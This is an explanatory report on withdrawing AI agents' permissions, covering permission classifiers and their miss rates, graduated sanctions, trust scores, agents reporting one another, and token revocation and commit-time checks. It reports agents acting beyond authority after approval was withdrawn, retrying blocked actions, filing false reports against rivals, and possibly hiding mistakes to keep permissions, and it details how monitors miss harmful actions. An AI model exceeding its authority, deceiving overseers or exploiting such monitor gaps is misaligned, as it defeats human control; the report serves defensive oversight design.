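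The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside its authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, a false alarm rate of 19.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. These made up 93 of the 253 changes, and 51 of those 93 were unauthorised. In an ordinary coding project, version control makes such edits easy to undo, but in this test some of the files recorded the state of jobs and stored data. The gap remains without these edits, because the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it did review. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised changes it reviewed.

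The choice of tasks matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to determine exactly what the user had authorised, which Anthropic had already identified as its main weakness. The classifier also had no access to the tool results that might have shown who owned a job. When the stakes were higher, it flagged more actions but did not get much better at telling the two kinds of target apart. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

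The definition of harm differed too. Ji and colleagues counted any change to an unauthorised item, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions were ones somebody had objected to. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Anthropic, March: artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
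| Ji and colleagues: all changes | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues: changes the classifier reviewed | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, after the improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The independent study is limited to one agent model and four simulated kinds of task, with one run per request. One kind of task, removing stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be about 64%. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, though a human reviewer agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has added rules and changed the classifier's default model since the test in April, so the current version may do better or worse.

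The results of other checks vary just as much from one test to another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six existing systems, including auto mode with other companies' models, and found harmful outcomes in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks on one benchmark but 35.3% to 94.1% on another.

A company should therefore choose test cases that resemble the failures it fears. If the maintenance agent picked the wrong entry from an address book, it took a permitted kind of action on the wrong target. This mistake is closer to Ji and colleagues' tasks than to a clearly dangerous command, so the company shouldn't count on catching 89% of such mistakes.

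### What a limit of three in a row achieves

Auto mode's limits show how a company can build a tolerable revocation condition from a check that makes mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 500 harmless calls in a session, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5%.

If Claude Code withdrew autonomy at the first denial, it would needlessly interrupt most sessions of this length. Three false alarms in a row are much rarer. There are 498 places where such a run could begin, so the chance is about

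498 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000.

The tolerance has a cost when the agent really is doing something harmful, because the agent can try again after a denial. If it makes three harmful attempts in a row, and the check has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching all three is

0.83³ ≈ 57%.

So there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Because the 17% is uncertain, the chance of catching all three attempts could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. With the 70.3% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for reviewed changes, that chance would be under 3%.

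These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue. If the classifier has no information showing that a company's mail server is trusted, it may block every message the agent sends there. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Ji and colleagues found that the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which produced further false alarms.

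The next table shows how much this matters. In the "clustered" column, the overall false alarm rate is still 0.4%, but half of all false alarms are followed by another, which is an invented figure. The last column assumes that the agent makes up to three harmful attempts in a row and stops when it loses its autonomy.

| Withdraw autonomy after | Harmless session interrupted, independent errors | Harmless session interrupted, clustered errors | At least one harmful attempt succeeds, independent errors |
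|---|---|---|---|
| 1 denial | 86.5% | 63% | 17% |
| 2 denials in a row | 0.8% | 39% | 31% |
| 3 denials in a row | 0.003% | 22% | 43% |

If errors were independent, a limit of two would look better than a limit of three, because it would let fewer harmful attempts succeed while interrupting fewer than 1% of harmless sessions. With clustered errors, a limit of two would interrupt 39% of harmless sessions, which makes the case for three much stronger. The average false alarm rate is the same in both columns, so a company can't choose a limit from that rate alone. It needs to replay whole sessions and count how often each limit would have taken effect.

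Published figures are only weak evidence of how much real denials cluster. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto contained a denial. If false alarms were independent and occurred at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls would have a 10% chance of at least one. If Gusto's sessions usually have more checked calls than that, either its denials are concentrated in a few sessions or its false alarm rate is lower than Anthropic's.

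Misses can cluster as well. For example, the classifier might wrongly decide that a user's vague request permits everything the agent is about to do. In the extreme case, it either catches all three harmful attempts or misses all three. It catches all three 83% of the time, compared with 57% if errors were independent, and misses all three 17% of the time, compared with 0.5%. When it misses all three, there are no denials to count, so neither limit can help.

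The limit of 20 guards against denials spread through a session, but it is the same however long the session runs. An agent that makes 5,000 harmless calls would trigger 20 false alarms on average, so it would reach the limit slightly more than half the time even if errors were independent. A company that runs agents for days might do better to count denials per thousand calls.

Reaching a limit also returns control to the user, the kind of reviewer that auto mode replaced. The user sees one request, and approving it turns auto mode back on. If the user is as inattentive as the testers, the withdrawal will prevent little harm. A user who has just seen three denials in a row may look more carefully, but none of these tests measured this.

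## Building a ladder of responses

Even a good check raises false alarms, so a company that suspends its agent at the first alarm will often be wrong, but waiting for certainty lets real failures continue. One option is to prepare several responses of increasing severity, which political scientists call graduated sanctions. A small first failure might lead to a warning, and a serious or repeated one to the loss of all permissions.

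### Why people punish by degrees

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. People who broke a rule for the first time usually received a small penalty, and penalties grew for serious or repeated offences. Ostrom thought small penalties were often enough because they showed the offender that others were watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. A heavy fine on someone who took extra water in a desperate year might only have caused resentment.

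Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied a similar idea to business in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warning letters, civil and criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, licence revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company won't cooperate and comes back down when it does. They warned that a regulator whose only sanction is revoking a licence will rarely use it, because revocation is out of proportion to most offences.

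George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. When small and large offences carry the same penalty, the penalty doesn't deter an offender from choosing the larger one.

### Which of these reasons apply to software

All three arguments assume an offender who remembers penalties and wants to avoid them. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, and points out that many agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next. Sanctions therefore have to work as access controls, which hold whether or not the agent remembers losing a privilege.

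Johnson calls this containment and distinguishes it from deterrence. Containment gives a company separate reasons to respond by degrees, because the agent may still be doing useful work and one failure is weak evidence of a lasting fault. Ostrom's leniency towards first offences still makes sense on these grounds, since a second failure makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but her concern about resentment probably doesn't apply.

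Deterring the agent itself is more doubtful. The company could describe the penalties in the agent's instructions, and an agent that plans ahead might take them into account. But an agent that acts to keep its permissions might also hide its mistakes.

Pressure on the agent's owners is easier to defend, because they do remember and plan. Suppose the department loses its maintenance agent for a week whether the agent sends out an old price list or the whole customer database. Stigler's point then applies to the department, which has little reason to work harder at preventing the database leak.

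But this pressure only affects people who lose something. The department will notice a suspension at once, but the developer of the underlying model may have thousands of other customers and hardly notice. Regulators can put pressure on developers more directly, as California's do with graded restrictions on driverless-car companies.

Johnson's ladder runs from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. At the higher levels, the system notifies the agent's operator, who can pause, repair and resume it. Agents that merely malfunction go into a time-limited quarantine, which reduces their influence without counting towards a ban. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest manipulation. This distinction matters to a company concerned with containment mainly because a broken agent will probably repeat the same error, whereas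 an attacker who controls an agent will look for another method.

The evidence for this ladder is very thin. Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios, and reports that no agent broke enough rules to reach the first level. Removing the sanctions changed none of the results. Yet Johnson also reports that honest or broken agents wrongly received higher-level sanctions at rates of 3.3% and 6.8%, which is hard to reconcile with sanctions that never took effect. Johnson accepts that the sanctions remain untested and keeps them because of Ostrom's work and the argument for containment.

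### Six rungs for the maintenance agent

After a problem with outside email, the company could use these six responses.

| Rung | What changes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent's owner receives a report and must reply | Nothing, unless the owner acts |
| Human approval | An engineer approves each outside email | Leaks that the engineer recognises |
| Rate limit | The agent may send ten outside emails a day | Harm that takes many messages |
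| Loss of one permission | The agent can't email outsiders | Leaks by outside email |
| Loss of a group | The agent can't email outsiders or query the customer database | Most leaks, except through deployment or of records it already holds |
| Full suspension | The agent has no permissions | Everything except work already under way |

The warning should go to a person, because an agent without memory will make the same mistake again. The company could also add a note to the agent's instructions, but it would then have to rely on the agent to follow the note.

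Claude Code's auto mode returns to human approval after repeated denials. This safeguard depends on how carefully the person reviews each request, and Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through. The maintenance agent probably sends few emails to outsiders, so an engineer could read each one properly. If the company also required approval for every database query, the engineer would soon stop reading the requests.

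A rate limit suits harm that builds up, such as spending or spam. Johnson also values it because agents can otherwise act at almost no cost. But one email can contain the entire customer list, so a limit of ten emails a day would do little to prevent a leak. Here the company should limit the number of customer records in each message, or leave the rate limit out of the ladder. A ladder for an agent that buys supplies might put a spending limit before human approval. The order should depend on how much harm each response prevents, which differs between permissions.

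### Severity and repetition

The earlier test for withdrawing a permission compares the permission's value with the chance of harmful use multiplied by the amount of harm. A failure's severity is evidence about the amount of harm, and repetition is evidence about the chance. Because the test multiplies chance and harm, a points system that adds severity and repetition can give bad answers.

Suppose an outdated price list costs $20 to correct and the agent is certain to send one every week, so the expected harm is $20 a week. A leak of customer records costs $50,000, and after one leak the engineers put the chance of another at 5% a week, so the expected harm is $2,500 a week. If the agent's access to outside email is worth $1,000 a week, it should keep that access in the first case and lose it in the second. A system that gave one point for each outdated price list and ten for each leak would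 treat ten outdated price lists as equal to one leak.

The company could use a table with a separate scale for each.

| Failure | First time | Second within 30 days | Third within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor:** a supplier receives an outdated price list | Warning | Warning, and an engineer looks for the cause | Human approval for outside email |
| **Serious:** the wrong colleague receives a few customers' records | Human approval for all email | Loss of email | Loss of email and the database |
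| **Grave:** a stranger receives customer records | Loss of outside email and the database | Full suspension | Full suspension |

Minor failures never lead to full suspension in this table, however often they occur. They do lead to an investigation, because an agent that keeps attaching the wrong file may one day attach a customer list. If the engineers find a fault that could expose customer data in this way, they should act on that risk instead of waiting for more minor failures.

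The company must also decide whether to count failures for each copy of the agent or across the whole model. If ten copies each leak once, separate counts would show only ten first offences, while a combined count would show a serious pattern. But a combined count would be unfair if one copy had a corrupted memory and the other nine were sound. The company could keep both counts and use the larger one to start an investigation. It should also carry an agent's record over to any replacement, since a new identity is very easy to create.

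### Failures that should skip rungs

Climbing one rung at a time makes sense only if the company can tolerate the next failure, such as another outdated price list. A second leak of the customer database would be intolerable, so the first leak should go straight to the upper rungs.

The company should also skip rungs when an agent has evaded an earlier restriction. If the company limits the agent's email and the agent finds another mail credential, a stricter limit on the original credential is pointless. The company should also skip rungs when an outsider seems to be controlling the agent through planted instructions, because the outsider may try the agent's other permissions within minutes, before the company has counted a second or third offence.

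A design from the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson does the opposite. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a ladder for the software tools that agents use to manage mobile networks. A tool moves from trusted to monitored, then to restricted, where it can only read, and finally to revoked. It must normally spend at least 24 hours as monitored and four hours as restricted. Even if one catastrophic event cuts its trust score from 80 to 20, it moves down only one step.

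A monitored tool can still make changes, so a trusted tool that did something disastrous would normally keep its write access for at least another day. Sharma and colleagues want to avoid cutting off a sound tool over a brief disturbance, such as a dip in performance during planned maintenance. That is a good reason to wait when the evidence is a noisy measurement, but a poor one when the logs show that the tool sent a customer database to an unauthorized recipient.

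The design allows some exceptions. A critical violation by a new tool during its learning period leads directly to revocation. Operators can also override the waiting times by rewriting the policy's thresholds. But an operator shouldn't have to edit the general policy to stop a dangerous tool. The company could keep waiting periods for measured thresholds and list the acts that are exempt from waiting.

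### AgentCap's trust score

A company can have software keep a running score instead of looking up each failure in a table. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this in a gate between an agent and its tools. The agent declares a purpose for each call, and the gate checks the request against a written policy. It might check whether a payment's recipient came from a source the company trusts. If the request passes, the gate issues a short-lived token for that operation.

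The gate also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. By default the score starts at 0.8. After an anomaly, which can be a refused request or a completed call that the surrounding system labels as anomalous, the score t becomes

t × (1 − 0.3).

After a normal outcome it becomes

t + 0.01 × (1 − t).

Three anomalies in a row therefore have these effects.

| Anomalies | Calculation | Score | Result |
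|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.800 | |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.560 | No permission revoked |
| 2 | 0.56 × 0.7 | 0.392 | The agent loses write access |
| 3 | 0.392 × 0.7 | 0.274 | The agent loses everything and goes into isolation |

Trust returns slowly because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1. The agent would need about 129 normal outcomes to climb from 0.274 back to 0.8. But an isolated agent can't earn those outcomes, because the gate issues it no tokens for making calls. The gate also refuses any request the agent makes, and each refusal counts as another anomaly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give no rule for ending the isolation or returning revoked permissions, so presumably a person has to do both.

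The first anomaly can also matter more than the table suggests, because each permission may have its own minimum score. In their sample banking policy, an agent needs at least 0.8 to send money. After one anomaly its score is 0.56, so the gate will refuse its next payment even if the payment is legitimate. As they describe the rules, that refusal counts as a second anomaly and a retry would count as the third, so an agent that made one mistake could be isolated for trying a legitimate payment and then retrying it.

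False alarms have a similar effect. If the gate wrongly refused every twentieth call, the agent's score would fall a little further each time, and the gate would isolate it at the seventh false refusal. But an agent that attempted something harmful on every thirtieth call would never be isolated, because the 29 normal outcomes in between would restore enough of the score. The gate might block each attempt, but the score would not reflect how serious the attempts were, because every anomaly lowers it by 30%, whether the agent forgot a preliminary step or tried to send money to a thief.

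The published tests don't resolve these problems. Across 23 settings, the gate isolated a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies and approved the legitimate request in every trial. Each trial included only one legitimate request, so the tests don't show how a mostly harmless agent would fare over hundreds of calls.

The system as a whole did better in tests with planted instructions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 33.2% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded without the gate. With the gate, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results support the gate's checks on individual requests but don't show what the trust score added.

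### A policy that misses slow decline

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, test a policy that also adjusts an agent's authority to its recent condition. At regular intervals it combines estimates of trust T, stability S and risk R into a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The policy then applies the first of these rules that fits:

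- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, lower the agent to the level that matches its new score.
- If readiness has been at least 0.05 above the current level's upper boundary for three intervals in a row, raise the agent by one level.
- Otherwise, leave the level alone.

The agent can lose authority only through the first rule, which depends on how fast readiness falls, not on how low it is. If readiness drops from 0.60 to 0.30 in one interval, the agent goes straight from level 3 to level 1. If it falls by the same amount in six steps of 0.05, no step exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3. It would stay there even if readiness fell to zero at that pace.

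The trigger is underinclusive because it covers only sudden changes, while the danger comes from an agent in poor condition holding too much authority. An agent could also decline slowly, for example if errors accumulated in its memory or the documents it relied on went out of date.

Shihab and colleagues measured the effect on 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period in which the agent's condition worsened. When the decline was sudden, the agent held more authority than its readiness justified for an average of 0.8 intervals. When they spread the same decline over 5 to 20 intervals, the average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9. A comparison policy that waited for three low readings before reducing authority averaged about 10 intervals in every case. It was slower to respond to a sudden decline but did eventually respond to a gradual one.

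They suggest, but did not test, combining an immediate restriction after a sharp drop with a second rule based on the level of readiness. For the maintenance agent, the company could suspend outside email at once if a check found a sudden rise in misdirected messages, and also if the error rate stayed above a fixed limit for three days. Both figures would need testing on the agent's own records, since the published simulation used invented signals and no real agent.

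### When agents report one another

Both designs assume that the signals behind the score can be trusted. In a system with several agents, some of that evidence may come from other agents. For example, the billing agent might report that the maintenance agent improperly sent it records. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) investigates what happens when agents can use such reports against each other.

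Language-model agents competed in three simulated settings, where they advertised products to simulated users on social media, ran rival chatbots, or fished a shared lake. Agents could report others for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the accused agent from the competition. Half the agents were well behaved. The other half had either been trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code and harmful medical advice, or received prompts to win at any cost, some of which encouraged false reports.

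At first, any report led to immediate removal. The agents with the bad training broke more rules, and in the advertising and chatbot settings they filed many false reports against competitors. Well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, the agents with the bad training reported mostly real offences, perhaps because they stood to gain from stopping others' overfishing.

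Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports across the three settings and four kinds of bad agent. They scored each method by how much faster it removed agents that broke the rules than agents that followed them. A score of 1 meant the method did no better than chance.

| Method | What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused agent goes immediately | 0.74 | 3.14 |
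| Checked | A small language model reviews the accusation first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but a reporter whose accusation fails the review is removed | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | Reports from agents with a poor record carry less weight | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | As above, but each false report costs more than the last | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did best in several settings where the bad agents filed many false reports. But it treated an honest mistake like deliberate abuse, and in one setting it was worse than chance. The escalating method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its worst score was higher than any other method's. A company that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would probably prefer the escalating method.

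Under the escalating method, an agent with v confirmed and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after a second. If true and false reports had equal weight, it would fall to 1/2 and then 2/5, and an agent could keep its starting reputation indefinitely by keeping false reports below a third of the total. Escalation prevents this because the penalties for false reports eventually outweigh the credit for true ones.

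Under the same formula, an honest agent that was wrong in only 1% of its reports would also fall below its starting reputation after about 3,300 reports. The experiments lasted 15 rounds, far too few to reveal this. Like other counts of failures, this one needs an expiry date or an adjustment for the amount of work done.

These experiments support escalating penalties for unreliable reporters. They don't test a ladder for the accused, who faced either removal or no penalty. They also measured only who got removed, not whether the threat of removal improved anyone's behaviour. The clearest lesson is that another agent's unchecked report shouldn't be enough to move the maintenance agent up the ladder.

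### One score or several

A single score can hide differences between kinds of failure. Sharma and colleagues combine five kinds of evidence, including unusual recommendations, falling network performance and access to equipment outside a tool's remit, into a score out of 100. In their example, an access violation lowers the score by 15 points. A tool with a perfect score would drop to 85, well above the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring, so it could access forbidden equipment once without a change in status.

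Unusual recommendations have a weight of 0.3, so a tool whose recommendations strayed halfway to the approved limit would also lose 15 points. It would get the same score as the tool that broke its limits, despite staying within its own. An operator who saw only the score couldn't tell whether to check the tool's recommendations or block its access.

Sharma and colleagues defend a single weighted score on the grounds that operators can see what each kind of evidence contributes and can easily add new kinds. Separate scores by category would keep both advantages. The maintenance agent could have one score for disclosing data, another for damaging systems, a third for exceeding its instructions and a fourth for poor work, each with its own ladder of responses. Faulty repairs would lead to a review of the agent's deployments, while disclosures would lead to the loss of its email and database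 access. The agent would no longer lose its email access over ten clumsy repairs, nor could it offset a leak with a long run of good ones.

Separate scores can hide a shared cause, however. Suppose the agent sends a file to the wrong person, deletes a folder nobody asked it to delete, and uses a credential it found in a settings file. Each is a first offence in its category, but together they suggest that the agent doesn't respect limits. The company should therefore also count failures across all categories. If the total is high, an engineer should investigate, but the total shouldn't trigger any automatic withdrawal of permissions.

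That total should not count one incident twice. In the Ericsson design, if the same action leads to two penalties for the same equipment within 60 seconds, only the larger one applies. Likewise, the company could record a query of the wrong table and the email that followed under both categories, but add only one to the total.

Counting failures separately by category also means the company moves up each ladder more slowly. If failures are spread evenly over four categories, a threshold that a combined score would have reached in a week may take a month to reach. The company should therefore use few categories and set each threshold lower than it would for a combined score.

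## Carrying out the withdrawal

Once the company has chosen a response for its maintenance agent, someone has to make every system involved stop accepting the agent's authority. An engineer can cancel a credential in seconds, but the agent may still be able to act for hours afterward.

### Following one order through the system

Suppose an engineer decides at 2:00 p.m. that the agent should lose outside email. The agent's mail credential, issued at 1:50, lasts until 2:50. At 1:55 a colleague approved a message to a supplier, which the company's mail gateway is holding until an attachment is ready. The agent's helper sends test results to a contractor, using a credential derived from the agent's own that lasts until 4:00. The mail service has also accepted the agent's request to send a notice to customers at 2:30.

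The engineer cancels the agent's credential. Depending on how the company built its systems, email could still go out in four ways.

| What remains | Why cancelling the credential may not stop it | When it ends if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own credential | The mail service accepts it without asking the server that issued it | 2:50 |
| The approved message | The gateway checked the approval at 1:55 and sends the message with its own credential | When the message goes out |
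| The helper | It has a separate credential | 4:00 |
| The customer notice | The mail service no longer needs the agent's credential to send it | 2:30, when the notice goes out |

Old approvals cause this problem in real software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined LangChain, an agent-building framework that can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. When the agent resumes, LangChain carries out the approved action without checking whether the approval still applies. In 23 test runs, something the approval depended on changed during the pause. LangChain made all 28 pending edits in those runs, although none was still validly authorised.

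Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about faults that vendors have since fixed in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval never covered. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common these faults are.

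Many companies apparently can't automate even the first step. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of IT and security leaders in a 2026 Delinea survey said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Delinea sells access controls, so it benefits from alarming answers, and the article gives no sample size. Other organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session, so the agent might keep working in the meantime.

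Respondents also often reported taking a day or longer to notice that an agent had accessed data outside its intended scope. A company that takes a day to notice this would gain little by cutting revocation time from an hour to a minute, so it should improve detection first.

### Revoking, expiring and checking again

Many agents hold OAuth tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way to cancel them. An agent often has two tokens. It presents an access token with each request to a service such as email, and when that token expires, it exchanges a refresh token for a new one. To cancel either token, the software holding it sends it to the authorisation server that issued it. The server checks that the token was issued to that software and then invalidates it.

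The standard requires servers to cancel refresh tokens on request but only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. If a server can't cancel access tokens, the agent's current one works until it expires. Cancelling only the access token can be worse, because the server may leave the refresh token in place, which the agent can use to get another access token.

The delay also depends on how the mail service checks tokens. Some services look up each token with the authorisation server, so they can refuse a cancelled one at the next request. Others accept self-contained tokens, which include all the information the service needs to check them. These services keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, unless the company builds a separate channel to notify them.

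The server's reply can also mislead the engineer, because the server reports success both when it cancels a token and when the token it received was already invalid. An engineer who pastes in the wrong string may therefore get the same reply as one who cancels the right token. Lodderstedt and colleagues intended the standard mainly for cleaning up tokens after a user logs out or uninstalls an app, not for defending against theft.

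Short-lived tokens limit the delay without requiring any message to the mail service. If the order comes at a random point in a token's life, the token has half its life left on average. Suppose the agent sends two emails a minute. With one-hour tokens, it would send 60 more on average and at most 120. With five-minute tokens, it would send 5 more on average and at most 10, but it would have to renew its token 12 times an hour. Expiry works only if the issuing server refuses the next renewal, and it has no effect on the customer notice that the mail service has already accepted.

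The third method is to check the agent's authority again at the moment an action takes effect.

| Method | How long the permission can outlast the order | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token revocation | Until every server has the update, or until expiry if the service accepts self-contained tokens | Derived credentials and accepted jobs survive |
| Short expiry | Until the token expires | The server renews the token, or a long job loses access halfway |
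| Check at the moment of effect | Not at all if one service controls both the approval and the action; otherwise until a short reservation expires | An action bypasses the check, or an outage blocks legitimate work |

### Authorisation at the moment of effect

Santos-Grueiro calls the third method commit-time authorization. Suppose an engineer approves a deployment and then withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing it. The code and its destination are exactly as they were, so a check that looks only for changes to them will pass, and the service will deploy the code without permission. Under commit-time authorization, the service must find a complete justification immediately before it acts. A justification has up to five parts:

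- a grant that nobody has withdrawn and that covers this exact action;
- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of the code, which must still hold;
- any earlier steps the action depends on, such as tests, which must be complete;
- a match between the action someone approved and the one the service is about to perform;
- a permitted route, so that a cancelled branch of the work can't make the request.

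The service checks these parts and performs the action in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between.

All the parts must also belong to the same justification. Suppose an engineer approves an edit to version 7 of a help page. The page is then updated to version 8, and a second engineer approves the edit for that version but later withdraws the approval. A careless check might allow the edit because the first engineer's approval is still live and the second engineer's was for the current version, even though no live approval covers an edit to version 8.

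An alternative is to tell the agent about the withdrawal and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of its conditions changed. Depending on the run, the agent got a notice, a tool for checking the current status, or neither. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority on services that did not recheck that authority.

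| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, mostly because the agents didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. The results with no signal are partly unfair to the models, whose tools could not have revealed some of the changes.

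When the services did recheck authority, no unauthorised action took effect, but the design guaranteed this because the services and the scoring used the same rule. A company still has good reason to combine the check with a notice to the agent. The check stops an agent that ignores a notice or acts before it arrives, and the notice saves a cooperative agent from repeatedly attempting something it can't do. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the company should put the block in place before sending the notice.

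In another test, agents fixed bugs and published their code. Three of the models made 12 attempts to publish to production after their approval was silently withdrawn. A service that checked only the code accepted all 12. In 12 matching runs, a service that also checked the approval refused to publish to production. In 11 of these, the agent then published to a staging area where it had separate permission, and in the other it stopped. This is more encouraging than Yang and colleagues' finding that agents often switch to more powerful tools after an error. But the instructions named staging as the fallback, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if it had to find its own alternative.

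### When another company controls the service

A single service can check an approval and act in one step only if it controls both the approval and the action. The maintenance agent's approvals are in the company's own systems, while its mail may go through an outside provider. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation, and the mail service uses it up when sending the message.

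A reservation can outlast a withdrawal. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the mail service might still accept it up to

τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued it. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second, the message could still go out up to 1.02 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation, even if the company withdrew its approval in the meantime.

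Shorter reservations reduce this gap but may expire before the agent can use them. When 16 workers shared one program on a desktop computer, almost none of their requests finished within 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99% finished within a second. On cloud machines, with a separate program for each worker, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. The process typically took about 50 milliseconds, so the delay is not a serious problem for an agent that sends email. However, Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals while a reservation was active only in simulated time.

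The method also works only if the company lists every relevant fact and sends every action through the check. If the agent can reach a second, unchecked mail service, it can bypass the check on the first.

### Confirming that nothing is left

Commit-time authorization decides on one action at a time. The engineer who gave the order at 2:00 also needs to know when the agent's old authority can no longer have any effect anywhere. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends with a certificate that this point has been reached. They call this state root-scoped authorization quiescence, where a root is a source of authority, such as the engineering department's grant to the maintenance agent.

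The company starts with a cut, a permanent record that the grant's epoch has ended. Each root has a numbered epoch, much like the authority epochs in Shajari's trading system. If the grant is in epoch 4, the company's systems can't issue, extend or delegate any permission under epoch 4 after the cut. The record also lists the services the old authority could reach and the messages in transit at the time. The cut comes first because otherwise the agent could create new credentials while engineers were cancelling the old ones. It does not stop work that someone has already authorised, such as the customer notice.

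Each service on the list then puts up a barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an action. Once the barrier is up, the service rejects every request made under epoch 4. Any requests it accepted earlier, including between the cut and the barrier, still stand, but the service must produce a receipt for each one and show that the request can't lead to any further action.

Work in transit needs to be tracked separately. When the helper has sent a message to a queue but the queue has not yet received it, both can correctly show as empty. Zhu and Wang therefore give every handover a unique number. For each one, the records must show that the recipient accepted it, that a barrier rejected it, or that it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

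Once the reports are in, the procedure returns one of three verdicts:

- **Stopped** (quiescent): every service has its barrier and has accounted for all the old work.
- **Not stopped** (not quiescent): there is evidence that something is still live, even if other information is missing.
- **Cannot tell** (indeterminate): no one has found anything live, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

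Neither of the last two becomes "stopped" just because time passes. An engineer who has waited an hour for the mail service to reply still can't tell whether "stopped" applies.

The cut ends the whole grant, not just permission for outside email. To remove only that permission, the company would have to issue a new grant without it in a later epoch, unless it had given outside email its own root when it first divided the agent's permissions.

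### The helper that two departments share

Suppose, as before, that the maintenance agent shares its helper with the billing department. The helper has queued an email to a contractor on the maintenance agent's behalf, and the company then withdraws that agent's authority.

If the company deletes everything that descends from the maintenance agent, billing's invoices stop too, although billing never withdrew its permission. If the company leaves the helper running, the contractor's email may go out under revoked authority. A broader or narrower revocation condition would not avoid both errors, because the same helper handles the invoices and the email.

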